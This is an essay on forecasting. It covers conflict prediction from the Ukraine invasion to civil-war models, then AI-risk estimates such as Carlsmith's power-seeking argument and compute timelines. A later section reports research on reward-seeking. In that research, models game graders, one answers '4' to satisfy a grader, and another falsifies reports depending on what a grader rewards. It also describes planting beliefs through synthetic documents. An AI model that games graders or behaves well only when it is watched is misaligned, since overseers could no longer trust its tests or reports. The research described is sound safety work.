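The clearest success of close observation came from intelligence agencies, in the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In the autumn of 2021 the United States saw Russian forces gathering near Ukraine. In early November, more than three months before the invasion, President Biden sent the CIA's director, William Burns, to Moscow to warn against an attack. A month later US officials told reporters that Russia planned an offensive with up to 175,000 troops as soon as early 2022. They had satellite images of troops and equipment, and secret information about Russian plans. In late January officials added that Russia had moved blood supplies towards the border, which suggested it was preparing for real casualties. Biden said on 18 February that he was convinced President Putin had decided to invade, and Russian troops attacked on 24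 February.

The news-based systems were not built for this. Mueller and colleagues state that their forecasts do not cover invasions of one country by another.

An invasion of a large country is easier to observe than an uprising because its preparations are slow and physical. The invading government has to move troops, fuel and field hospitals over weeks or months, which satellites can photograph, and it has to write plans and give orders, which spies can obtain. Before the Arab uprisings there was no staging area to photograph, and most of the people who later protested had not yet decided to. They decided within days, partly by watching what others did. A coup falls in between because a plan exists, but only a few people know it and they need little visible preparation.

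A visible build-up of troops did not show whether Russia would attack. Russia massed more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then pulled some of them back without attacking, so anyone who treated every build-up as a warning would have raised a false alarm that April. The following winter, French military intelligence doubted that Russia would invade because the cost would be so high, and Ukraine's president publicly played down the danger, although both knew about the troops. The American warnings were probably firmer because of secret information about Russia's plans. How often such information leads to a correct warning is unknown, because measuring it would require a list of the build-ups that US agencies judged, including those that came to nothing, and most of that record is secret.

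## Does theory or structure still help once detailed data exist?

The ICEWS event data come in more than 300 categories, from denying responsibility to ethnic cleansing, and a forecaster must choose which to count. An algorithm can pick the categories that best fit past wars, or the forecaster can start from a theory of how wars begin. The forecaster must also decide whether to keep slow-changing conditions such as poverty in the model, since recent events may already reflect them.

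Theory had a poor forecasting record when researchers took up these questions. In *Forecasting Civil Wars*, the political scientists Robert Blair and Nicholas Sambanis recount that models based on Fearon and Laitin's theory of civil war forecast badly, and models based on a rival theory by the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler did little better. Theories of state repression generally failed to predict repression. Nathaniel Beck, King and Zeng had argued in 2000 that causal theories that fail to forecast are of "dubious validity and marginal value". But Blair and Sambanis also faulted how forecasters used event data. Most had merged the hundreds of ICEWS categories into a few totals, such as all hostile acts, which are too broad to represent any particular theory.

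### A dispute over 11 civil wars

Blair and Sambanis built a small model from research on contentious politics, which studies how protest, repression and rebellion reinforce one another. Its variables track the steps by which a conflict escalates or calms down, and it estimates the chance that a civil war will begin within the next one or six months. Its AUC was 0.82 for the one-month forecasts and 0.85 for the six-month forecasts, and as high as 0.92 in other versions.

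Blair and Sambanis compared the escalation model with four more mechanical ways of using event data. One sorted events into four broad types, and another scored each event on a scale from conflict to cooperation. They reported that the escalation model beat the alternatives "consistently and sometimes dramatically". It also beat models based on countries' slowly changing conditions, and they concluded that over short periods the process of escalation can substitute for structure.

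Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021), in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, re-examined the analysis and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that Blair and Sambanis had implemented two of the structural models incorrectly. Blair and Sambanis had also scored their forecasts for the first half of 2016 by whether a civil war was under way rather than whether one had begun, so a forecast could count as correct because of a war that had started earlier.

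The main objection concerned the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false alarm rate as the warning threshold falls from a level that flags no cases to one that flags every case. AUC is the area under this curve. The test data contained only 11 onsets, so recall jumps by 1/11, or about nine percentage points, each time the threshold passes one of them, and the curve looks like a staircase. The area under the staircase is exactly the share of pairs of one onset and one non-onset that the model ranked correctly.

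Smoothing replaces the staircase with a curve of an assumed shape. A common method assumes that the risk scores of onsets and of non-onsets each follow a bell curve, after some rescaling. The ROC curve is then

recall = Φ(a + b × Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a measures how far apart the two bell curves are, and b compares their widths. The area under it is Φ(a / √(1 + b²)).

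With few onsets, smoothing can change which model has the higher AUC. Suppose model A ranks ten of 11 onsets above 90% of the quiet cases, but ranks the last onset above only 1% of them. Its unsmoothed AUC is (10 × 0.90 + 0.01) / 11, or 0.82. Model B ranks all 11 onsets above 78% of the quiet cases, so its AUC is 0.78. But a bell curve fitted to A's onsets has to be very wide to cover the one bad miss, and this lowers A's smoothed AUC to about 0.75, while B's stays at 0.78.

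Smoothing is meant to estimate the curve that many more onsets would produce, which is a reasonable goal. With hundreds of onsets, the smoothed and unsmoothed curves usually have similar areas under them. Eleven onsets are too few to check whether the bell-curve assumption behind smoothing holds.

Beger and colleagues found that several of the mechanical models beat the escalation model on the unsmoothed curves. Blair and Sambanis (2021) replied in *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?* that this result depended on a "minor technical question" and that the choice of curve was subjective. They extended their analysis to other measures and versions of the escalation model, and reported that it did as well as the alternatives or better.

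Both sides therefore accept that the choice of curve affects which model wins, so the victory is insecure whichever curve is better. The unsmoothed curve is easier to defend because it needs no assumption about shape. Even the smoothed results don't show a clear winner. If the escalation model and a rival were equally good, chance would produce a gap as large as the reported one between 14% and 34% of the time, depending on the rival. The 95% interval for the escalation model's AUC of 0.85 runs from 0.66 to 0.95, and halving its width would take roughly four times as many onsets.

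A small model drawn from theory seems to forecast about as well as models that use event data mechanically, and it is easier to explain, but the dispute doesn't show that theory makes forecasts more accurate. The reply's claim of "as well as or better" is weaker than the original article's, and Blair and Sambanis say that forecasters should test the value of theory, not assume it. Beger and colleagues think the contest between theory and machine learning is unproductive, and would use forecasting to test theories.

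### Adding events to a model of grievances

Chiba and Gleditsch, working for the Task Force, asked how much event data add to a good structural model. They started with a grievance model, which measures whether a country shuts large ethnic groups out of power and whether some groups are much poorer than others. An earlier version correctly identified eight of the 26 conflicts that began in 2000–2009, while a model based on the usual national measures identified four.

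They added monthly ICEWS counts of hostile acts by governments against civilians and opponents, and by opponents against governments. They forecast wars over territory and wars over control of the government separately, counting conflicts with more than 25 deaths. In one test, they split the country-months at random into four parts and forecast each part from the other three. In another, they used data up to 2012 to forecast 2013–14. These are the AUCs for onsets:

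| Test | Grievance model | Grievance model plus events | Events only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory, random split | 0.864 | 0.865 | 0.693 |
| Government, random split | 0.819 | 0.863 | 0.660 |
| Territory, 2013–14 | 0.905 | 0.932 | 0.636 |
| Government, 2013–14 | 0.884 | 0.868 | 0.592 |

The events-only model did far worse than the grievance model in every test. The comparison somewhat favors the grievance model, though, which also includes the time since a country's last conflict, a strong predictor that the events-only model lacks.

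Adding events to the grievance model changed the AUC by between −0.016 and +0.044. Events improved forecasts of wars over government in the random split but not in 2013–14, and forecasts of wars over territory in 2013–14 but not in the random split. If hostile acts were a reliable sign of one kind of war, events should have improved forecasts of that kind in both tests. Chiba and Gleditsch describe the improvement as modest and suggest that events help most where the structural model fits poorly.

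Their forecasts of how wars end show how unstable such scores can be. Only three territorial conflicts ended in 2013–14, and in forecasting those endings the events-only model had an AUC of 0.939, against 0.515 for the grievance model. In the random split, the grievance model had the higher AUC, 0.810 against 0.631.

Slow-changing conditions can help a forecaster interpret events. In 2005, ICEWS recorded many hostile events in Australia, probably because of the Cronulla riots, in which surfers and young people of Middle Eastern origin clashed in a Sydney suburb. The events-only model therefore gave Australia a fairly high risk of civil war. The grievance model accounts for whether a country contains excluded groups with a reason to rebel, which event counts don't measure.

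### Is past violence enough?

Some researchers think forecasters can leave out both slow conditions and event types. An autoregressive model forecasts a quantity from its own past values. For monthly deaths in a country, it might be

deaths this month = c + φ₁ × (deaths last month) + φ₂ × (deaths two months ago) + …

where c and the φs are numbers estimated from past data. Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025), in *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, report that such models matched or beat more complex ones across several countries and specifications. Structural variables often added little or made the forecasts worse. An extra variable can do harm because the researcher has to estimate its effect from limited data, and the error in that estimate enters every forecast.

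Chadefaux and Schincariol argue that fighting leads to more fighting, comes in bursts and changes as the two sides adapt, so a model of recent violence captures the process that matters. On this view, autoregression applies a theory of conflict, so they don't regard its success as evidence against theory.

Their result applies mainly to violence that is already under way. If a country has had no deaths for years, every term in the equation except c is zero, so the forecast is c whatever else is happening there. Chiba and Gleditsch left ongoing wars out of their onset forecasts, so they tested the cases where an autoregressive model has the least information. The two findings are therefore compatible. Mueller and Rauh's conflict-history model did poorly on first outbreaks because it also had little information to use.

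Kushwaha, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction*, forecast something else again, which was how large a conflict becomes. They used ACLED records to group events in Africa into 5,659 chains of related violence, linking neighbouring areas when violence in one helped to predict violence in the other. They then described each chain with 22 data sets on climate, geography, roads, the economy and population. An algorithm sorted the chains into three types:

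- "Major unrest" spreads through densely populated areas with good infrastructure, and includes the Boko Haram insurgency.
- "Local conflicts" usually stay within one country and last from a few months to a year.
- "Sporadic and spillover events" are small and often happen in poor, thinly populated areas.

Knowing a chain's type gave almost no information about its size, whether Kushwaha and colleagues measured size by deaths, duration or spread. The uncertainty about size was about 1.3 bits, and knowing the type reduced it by less than 0.1 bits. A machine-learning model that used the background indicators directly beat random guessing. But when the researchers trained a separate model for each type, accuracy usually fell, and at best it rose slightly. The title's claim that indicators "hurt" prediction refers to sorting conflicts by these background conditions, and doesn't mean that a model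 always does worse when it includes them.

This study can't show whether structure helps to forecast onset, because every case in it was already a conflict. Its indicators also leave out the Task Force's four variables. Kushwaha and colleagues excluded infant mortality because few data sets cover all of Africa in enough detail, and none of their six categories concerns political institutions. The study does suggest that once fighting has started, a place's wealth, terrain and population do little to predict how bad it will get.

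### Two theories of communal violence

Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026), in *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, tested whether theories add anything to a model that already has a record of past violence. They studied communal violence in West Africa, such as the clashes between farmers and herders in Nigeria. Some theories attribute this violence to the environment, including drought and competition for land, and others to governance, including government favouritism towards one group and distrust of local leaders.

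They divided the region into grid cells about 55 kilometres across, estimated their models on data for 2012–2019 and forecast each three-month season of 2020. All the models included population density and night-time light, a rough measure of wealth. The researchers then added variables on the environment, governance, past conflict, or several of these. They scored the models by the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. Random forecasts score about the base rate, which was around 6% in 2020.

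When the models left out past conflict, both groups of theories improved the forecasts, and the environmental variables helped more. When the models included it, neither group made much difference. Changing the algorithm's random starting point often changed the score more than adding a theory did. Mittermaier and Gottwick explain that if drought or bad government causes violence, the record of violence already reflects their effects. They therefore distrust studies that show a theory improving a model that leaves out conflict history.

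They recommend examining the full model with SHAP values, which divide a forecast among the variables that produced it. A variable's SHAP value is its average effect on the forecast across every possible order of adding the variables. Suppose a model puts a place's risk at 3% with no information, 20% with past violence alone, 9% with trust in leaders alone, and 22% with both. Trust adds two points if it comes last and six if it comes first, so its SHAP value is four. Past violence gets 15, and the two sum to the 19-point rise. A theory's variables can therefore have a sizeable SHAP value even if removing them would barely change the forecast.

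By this measure, governance had significantly more influence than the environment on forecasts for 2020, which reverses the ranking from the models without conflict history. The SHAP result is probably the better guide to what the full model uses, but it doesn't show that distrust causes violence. Distrust may also result from earlier fighting, and the algorithm can't separate cause from effect.

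Mittermaier and Gottwick predicted whether any communal violence would occur in a given cell and season, so most of the predictable cases were probably places that had seen it recently. They note that a model trained only on past violence can't anticipate conflict where it is new, and that broader models might detect warning signs there. They didn't score those cases separately, so this possibility remains untested.

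### Does a longer horizon favour structure?

The value of slow-changing conditions may depend on how far ahead a forecast looks. In the conference slides *Open Event Data and the Prospects for Near-Real-Time Forecasting Models*, Schrodt (2015) observes that models using different methods keep reaching about 80% accuracy for forecasts six to 24 months ahead, and that few if any replicable models do better. Accuracy also falls only slowly as the forecast window gets longer. Schrodt infers that long-term conditions matter more than triggers. An assassination or a disputed election can't be seen two years ahead, so if forecasts depended on triggers, accuracy should fall much more over that time.

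The Task Force's results fit this pattern, since its model was still 75% accurate with data from four years before an onset. But steady accuracy across lead times mostly reflects a model's inputs. Poverty and regime type change slowly, so a model based on them has nearly the same information 24 months ahead as six months ahead. Its accuracy would hardly fall even if triggers determined which fragile countries collapsed. Models that use faster-changing information do lose accuracy, as Soltani and colleagues' news-based forecasts did between three months and six.

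A longer window also makes forecasting easier in one respect, because someone who forecasts that a war will begin within two years doesn't have to know the month. The flat curve therefore supports using slow conditions for long forecasts, but it doesn't show that triggers are unimportant. In the same slides, Schrodt calls newsworthy events "just right" for forecasting political change, because structural indicators change too slowly and social media too quickly.

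Mueller and Rauh (2016), in *Why we fail to prevent civil wars*, match the type of analysis to the stage of a conflict. While the risk is latent, long-term conditions matter most, because they separate dangerous countries from safe ones. Once a specific conflict is taking shape, forecasters need to follow changes from month to month or year to year. Because most conflicts recur, the period after a war resembles the one just before it, and these short-term changes are useful again. The right policies are different after a war, however.

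This scheme explains much of the disagreement among the studies. Chadefaux and Schincariol's autoregressive models suit a current or recent war, where past violence is informative. The grievance model was good at identifying countries at risk of a new conflict. The evidence is weakest for the latent phase. In Mueller and Rauh's later test on first outbreaks, news was more useful than slow-changing conditions, but the test looked only one month ahead. Slow-changing conditions may contribute more over several years, as PRIO's successful forecast for Burkina Faso suggests. They can also become less useful as the causes of instability change.

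Mueller and Rauh also explain why governments tend to wait for the later stages. Their model forecasts, a year ahead, whether a civil war with at least 1,000 deaths will break out. It uses news topics and whether the country already had an armed conflict with at least 25 deaths. The model caught almost 90% of outbreaks but also gave false alarms in 20% of the country-years without one. Because civil wars begin in only about 2% of country-years, about one in 12 of those warnings would be correct. Forecasts that an existing war will continue are right far more often.

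They estimate that a government could prevent one conflict with three interventions instead of five by waiting for a war to start. They think this gain is too small to justify the delay, because stopping a war is much harder than preventing one.

### How accurate could forecasts become?

Schrodt's 80% could be a limit on what anyone can forecast. The political scientists Lars-Erik Cederman and Nils Weidmann argue for such limits in *Predicting Armed Conflict: Time to Adjust Our Expectations?*, a 2017 article in *Science*. They reject the hope that big data will produce valid forecasts of political violence by "brute force" without theory. Blair and Sambanis cited this argument in support of the escalation model, but the dispute over the curves makes that model weak evidence for the argument.

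A forecaster who knows every country's risk exactly can still have an AUC of only about 0.8. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 of 100 countries each have a 0.5% chance of an onset this year, and the other 20 each have an 8% chance. On average there will be two onsets, 1.6 of them in the risky group. Flagging all 20 risky countries gives a recall of 80%, a precision of 8%, and an AUC of about 0.81. Nobody could do better without information that separates the risky countries from one another. An AUC of 0.8 therefore can't show on its own whether a better model is possible.

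Many models reach similar scores, which could mean that forecasts are near a ceiling on accuracy or that the models rely on the same few sources, as most of them do. Mittermaier and Gottwick attribute the uncertainty in current forecasts to randomness in conflict, a changing world, and poor or missing data on many risk factors. Better measurement could reduce only the last. Kushwaha and colleagues think progress may depend on finding new kinds of indicators, because the common ones contain so little signal.

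The limit on forecasting accuracy also depends on what information the forecaster can get. American officials foresaw the invasion of Ukraine with secret information that no public data set contained, so the limit on forecasts from public data doesn't apply to everyone.

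## How well do broad arguments about AI risk work as forecasts?

The Task Force had 141 past episodes of instability to learn from. Nobody has such a list for AI catastrophes, so people who estimate the risk usually argue from general premises about how advanced systems will behave, how much computing power they need and how people will respond. Some of these broad arguments conclude with a probability, and others with a date.

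### A chain of six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, worked out one such argument in detail at the foundation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand fairly accurately what gaining power would let them do. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He argues that because power helps with almost any goal, a system with faulty goals would have a reason to take power from people and resist correction.

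The argument has six claims about the years up to 2070. Carlsmith gave each claim a probability, assuming the earlier claims are true, and multiplied the six probabilities. The last column of the table shows what the product would be if the claim in that row were certain and the other five probabilities stayed the same.

| Claim | Carlsmith's probability | Total if this claim were certain |
|---|---|---|
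| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 12.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% |
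| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically cuts the value of humanity's possible future | 95% | 5.4% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. The result is proportional to each probability, so halving any one of them halves it. Raising either of the two 40% probabilities could increase it the most, because they are the furthest from 100%.

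In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total from 5% to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the six claims. Changing only one claim to reach 10% would have meant raising one of the two 40% figures to about 78%. Smaller changes to several claims can have the same effect. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five takes the total to 12%, and subtracting ten points from each takes it to 1.8%. A subjective probability is hard to defend to within ten points. When Carlsmith put in low and high figures, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood".

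AI has advanced quickly since 2021, which bears most directly on the first two claims, that powerful agents are coming and that companies will want to build them. If both were certain, Carlsmith's other four figures would give 9.9%, roughly double the original estimate. Any further rise would have to come from the claims about how hard the systems are to align and how well people respond when something goes wrong.

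The probabilities of those claims may change, though, if the systems arrive early. Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of alignment allowed for 50 years of work on the problem. If APS systems arrive around 2030, researchers will have had about ten, and the 40% should probably rise. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the forecaster makes adjustments like this at every step, and Carlsmith warns that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier claims have already come true. For example, Carlsmith expects smaller failures to serve as warnings before any AI system does a trillion dollars of damage. If the damage happens anyway, governments and companies will have already mishandled those warnings, so they are more likely to fail again than they seem today.

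The number of steps can also bias the result. People hesitate to give any claim a very high probability, so each extra claim tends to lower the final estimate. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three claims, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But Carlsmith had already settled on the six original figures and tried to make the new ones consistent with them, so the agreement is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference. The estimate also leaves out catastrophes that power-seeking systems could cause without all six claims being true, for which Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two.

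In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest on AI forecasts, Bates argues that a single figure for each step is misleading when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Suppose an argument has two steps, and the true probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Each step averages 50%, so the product averages 25%. But three times out of four the true product is 9% or less, and the average is high only because the product is 81% in the remaining case. Bates puts the best estimate of the risk at about 1.6% and thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. This is a useful description of the uncertainty, but it matters less for decisions, because someone who faces the event once and can't find out which case applies should still act on the average.

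### Dates from computing power

Carlsmith's 65% for the first claim drew partly on other work at Open Philanthropy, where Ajeya Cotra had completed a draft report on AI timelines in 2020. Cotra asked when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution. The model compares two quantities for each year:

affordable computation = spending on one training run × computation per dollar

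required computation = requirement with 2020 methods ÷ improvement in methods since 2020

Transformative AI becomes possible when developers can afford as much computation as training it requires. Spending, prices and the efficiency of training methods all have past trends that a forecaster can extend and check each year. The computation required with 2020 methods has no such trend, and Cotra estimated it partly from biology. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 30 years performs about 10²⁴ in total. Repeating all the computation in the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors would take about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra gave some weight to both figures and more to estimates between them.

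The forecast date depends mostly on that range. If affordable computation, adjusted for better methods, grew tenfold every two years (an invented rate), each tenfold increase in the computation required would delay transformative AI by two years. The two biological figures differ by 17 factors of ten, so the dates they imply would be 34 years apart. A forecaster who predicted spending and prices correctly could therefore still be wrong by decades.

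In 2020, Cotra's median date was around 2050. Two years later Cotra moved it to about 2040, partly after concluding that AI able to automate research would be enough to transform the economy. That lowered the requirement, the input nobody can measure, and accounted for a large part of the change. The revision doesn't show that the 2020 forecast was wrong, since a median of 2050 leaves plenty of probability for earlier dates. But a ten-year move in two years suggests that the method only loosely constrains the date.

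Tom Davidson's 2023 model, also from Open Philanthropy, starts from similar inputs but adds a feedback loop in which AI systems take over part of the research on chips and software, both improve faster, and the next systems arrive sooner. The model mainly estimates the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive work and AI that could do all of it, and Davidson's median was about three years. The result depends heavily on how strong the feedback is, and researchers had seen very little of it when Davidson built the model. In late 2026, some of the sharpest disagreements over AI timelines are about the strength of this feedback.

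Both models bear on when Carlsmith's first claim might come true, but not on the later claims in his argument. Neither estimates the chance that people lose control of the systems.

### Is there any basis for the numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on estimates of extinction risk at all. They don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability, but they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways, none of which works for extinction risk.

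An insurer estimates a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a slightly different group changes the estimate by perhaps 20%. Forecasters of extinction from AI have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is relevant to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

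Forecasts of asteroid risk rest on a tested theory. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in recorded history, but thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, and data from nuclear tests help to show how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. Forecasts of AI risk have no equivalent theory, because the unknowns are about technology and politics rather than physics. Narayanan and Kapoor mention models that assume an AI system needs as much computation as a brain, and call such assumptions far more tenuous than those behind asteroid forecasts.

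Forecasters are then left with their own judgement. In a tournament in late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records on other questions, spend months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The experts' upper quartile was at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the written explanations contained no quantitative models and mostly resembled the speculation of ordinary people. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, since people who think AI is world-changing are more likely to study it. Carlsmith has a similar doubt, because the friends and colleagues who discussed the argument were "heavily selected" for worrying about the risk.

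Narayanan and Kapoor think a good record on other questions can't tell us whom to trust about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Using the logarithmic score, it would take about 100 million forecasts from each to show with 95% confidence which is better. This is the weakest part of their case, because they assume that the two forecast different events, so chance differences between the two sets hide the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, a rough calculation gives about 100,000 forecasts each, or about 1,000 if every event has a true probability below 1%. Few forecasters have a record like that, but someone could build one. It still wouldn't show that skill at forecasting rare events in general carries over to AI.

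The main reply is that refusing to estimate the risk doesn't avoid a bet on the future, because our actions, Carlsmith writes, "will often express 'bets'" about it even when nobody states a forecast. Suppose, using invented figures, that a safety measure costs $50 billion and would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, and that we value the loss at $1,000 trillion. The measure is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.05%, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that or the measure would not work.

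Narayanan and Kapoor object that this kind of calculation justifies almost any measure if the possible loss is large enough, however weak the evidence for the risk. They compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because the possible reward is infinite. The example also assumes that the measure would cut the risk by a tenth, which is as much a guess as the size of the risk.

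A reader's comment below the essay raises a different objection. If the forecasts are too poor to support restrictions on AI development, they are also too poor to support the essay's confident claim that such restrictions would probably increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's defence is that the burden of proof falls on people who want to limit others' freedom, and they prefer policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. This approach works for measures with small downsides but gives less guidance on burdensome ones, where a government might reasonably act if the risk were 3% but not if it were 0.38%.

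Both sides also face the problem that an estimate already includes a guess about what people will do. Carlsmith's figure is as low as 5% partly because companies and governments may respond to early failures, so a minister who read it as a reason not to respond would undermine one of its assumptions. The minister needs to know the risk with and without a given policy, but Carlsmith's report sets aside the question of which measures would help.

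The objection is a good reason not to treat 5% as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. It is also stronger against some parts of the argument than others. Nobody can check the probability of extinction against a record of past cases, but researchers can look for evidence on some of the steps that would lead to it.

### Do models learn to please their graders?

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) rearranged Carlsmith's six claims so that readers could match them with evidence. It added the precondition that some systems will know that they are AI and whether they are in training or in use. A system that can tell the difference could behave well only when its behavior affects its training.

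This bears on the claim that power-seeking systems will be much easier to build than safe ones that people would want to use. Carlsmith gave this claim a probability of only 40%, partly because training that selected strongly against visible power-seeking might do much to prevent it, and partly because ordinary testing should reveal many problems before release. Both reasons assume that good behaviour under supervision is a sign of good behaviour elsewhere.

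Much of the supervision happens during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model trained this way may learn to pursue what the grader rewards instead of what its developers wanted. This is hard to detect because the two usually coincide. In one case where they didn't, a model was told to give a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggested that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

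In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency by changing what models believed about their graders. Telling a model in the prompt what its grader rewards is unreliable because the model may not believe it. The researchers instead trained the models further on invented news articles, academic papers and textbooks that presented the claim as fact.

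They made two copies of each model. One copy read documents implying that graders reward a certain way of writing code, called list comprehensions, while another authority prefers for-loops, which do the same job. The other copy read the reverse. The authority was the user, the leadership of OpenAI or, as a control, a fictional EU regulation. The measure is

grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share of comprehensions when the grader opposes them)

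If the first copy uses comprehensions in 75% of its answers and the second in 35%, the gap is 40 points. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that always obeys the other authority has a gap of −100. The second copy matters because reading a lot about comprehensions could make a model use them more often even if graders had no influence on it. That effect would raise both shares and cancel out of the gap.

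The team applied this to several versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Across three coding styles, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The gap stayed near zero when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

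The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. In another, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The model's beliefs about what its grader rewarded had only a slight effect on how honestly the early version behaved, but a large effect on the late version.

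The team checked that the gap measures what they intended by testing it on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its scoring. The retrained model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The team also trained three models to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, each model's gap was largest for the authority it had been trained to flatter.

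The experiment supports the idea that reinforcement learning can make a model's good behaviour depend on what it thinks its grader wants. It weakens both of Carlsmith's reasons for optimism, because such a model may pass a test for honesty by working out that the test rewards honesty. Training against bad behaviour may then teach it what graders look for without changing its motives.

It is still a long step from these results to catastrophe. None of the tests gave a model a chance to gain power, and the results come from one run, before the safety training that a released model goes through. Højmark and colleagues' definition also covers both models that value approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some other goal, such as future influence. That difference is central to Carlsmith's argument, because a system needs aims beyond the current task before it would benefit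 from deceiving its developers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high score in the current episode of training, and argues that related motives carry different risks. A model that wants only that score might cheat constantly but have little reason to try to take over.

### How does a habit spread when nobody rewards it?

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical account of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. They call the account Trait Selection Decomposition and checked it on several models and training set-ups. They hope measurements will give researchers a common basis for comparing and testing the qualitative arguments that still dominate the subject.

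Related work borrows its mathematics from population genetics. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which in its simplest form is

change in a trait's average = covariance of trait and fitness ÷ average fitness

Here fitness means how strongly training reinforces an answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of a model's answers show some habit, and that those answers succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50%. If each round of training copies answers in proportion to their success, the habit's share rises to 23% after one round and about 61% after ten, even though the habit itself is never rewarded. In the paper's toy experiment, traits that correlated with reward rose, traits that correlated negatively with it fell, and a trait that no answer displayed could not change.

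Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Similarly, in an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

Researchers can test this theory, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor found no testable theory behind the extinction estimates. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a practical use. Its developers predicted how behaviours would change during reinforcement learning from how common they were beforehand and how much reward they earned, which worked better than using starting frequency alone. But such equations need the link between a trait and reward as an input. They don't show which traits future training will favour, or what a model with those traits would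 do if it had the chance to take power.

People also draw opposite conclusions from the good behaviour of current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), the Anthropic researcher evhub considers most current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about later ones.

### Same evidence, different dates

Forecasts from November 2026 show how far apart informed people can be after seeing much the same systems.

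| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | "Minimal AGI" before 2028 | Over 50%, provisionally 65% |
| Paul Christiano, Alignment Research Center | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, without a slowdown | 1 in 3 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Intelligence explosion, with AI better than any human expert, before 2029 | Over 50% |
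| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind | The same event | About 20% |

Digg reported Legg's forecast. Christiano's is in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), and Patel's own is in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). The forecasts differ partly because their definitions differ. Legg's "minimal AGI" is a lower bar than superintelligence, so Legg could be right about 2028 even if Erdil is right to doubt an explosion before 2029.

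Kokotajlo and Erdil answered the same question in a conversation that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil attributes most of their disagreement to the software-only singularity, the idea that AI systems could improve themselves very quickly on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose each doubling in the efficiency of AI software doubles the amount of research the systems can do. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, it arrives in three-quarters of the time, and progress keeps accelerating. If it takes three times as much, it arrives in one and a half times the time, and progress slows down. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence that the acceleration would last. Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that weaknesses such as the need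 for huge amounts of data will then disappear fairly quickly. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

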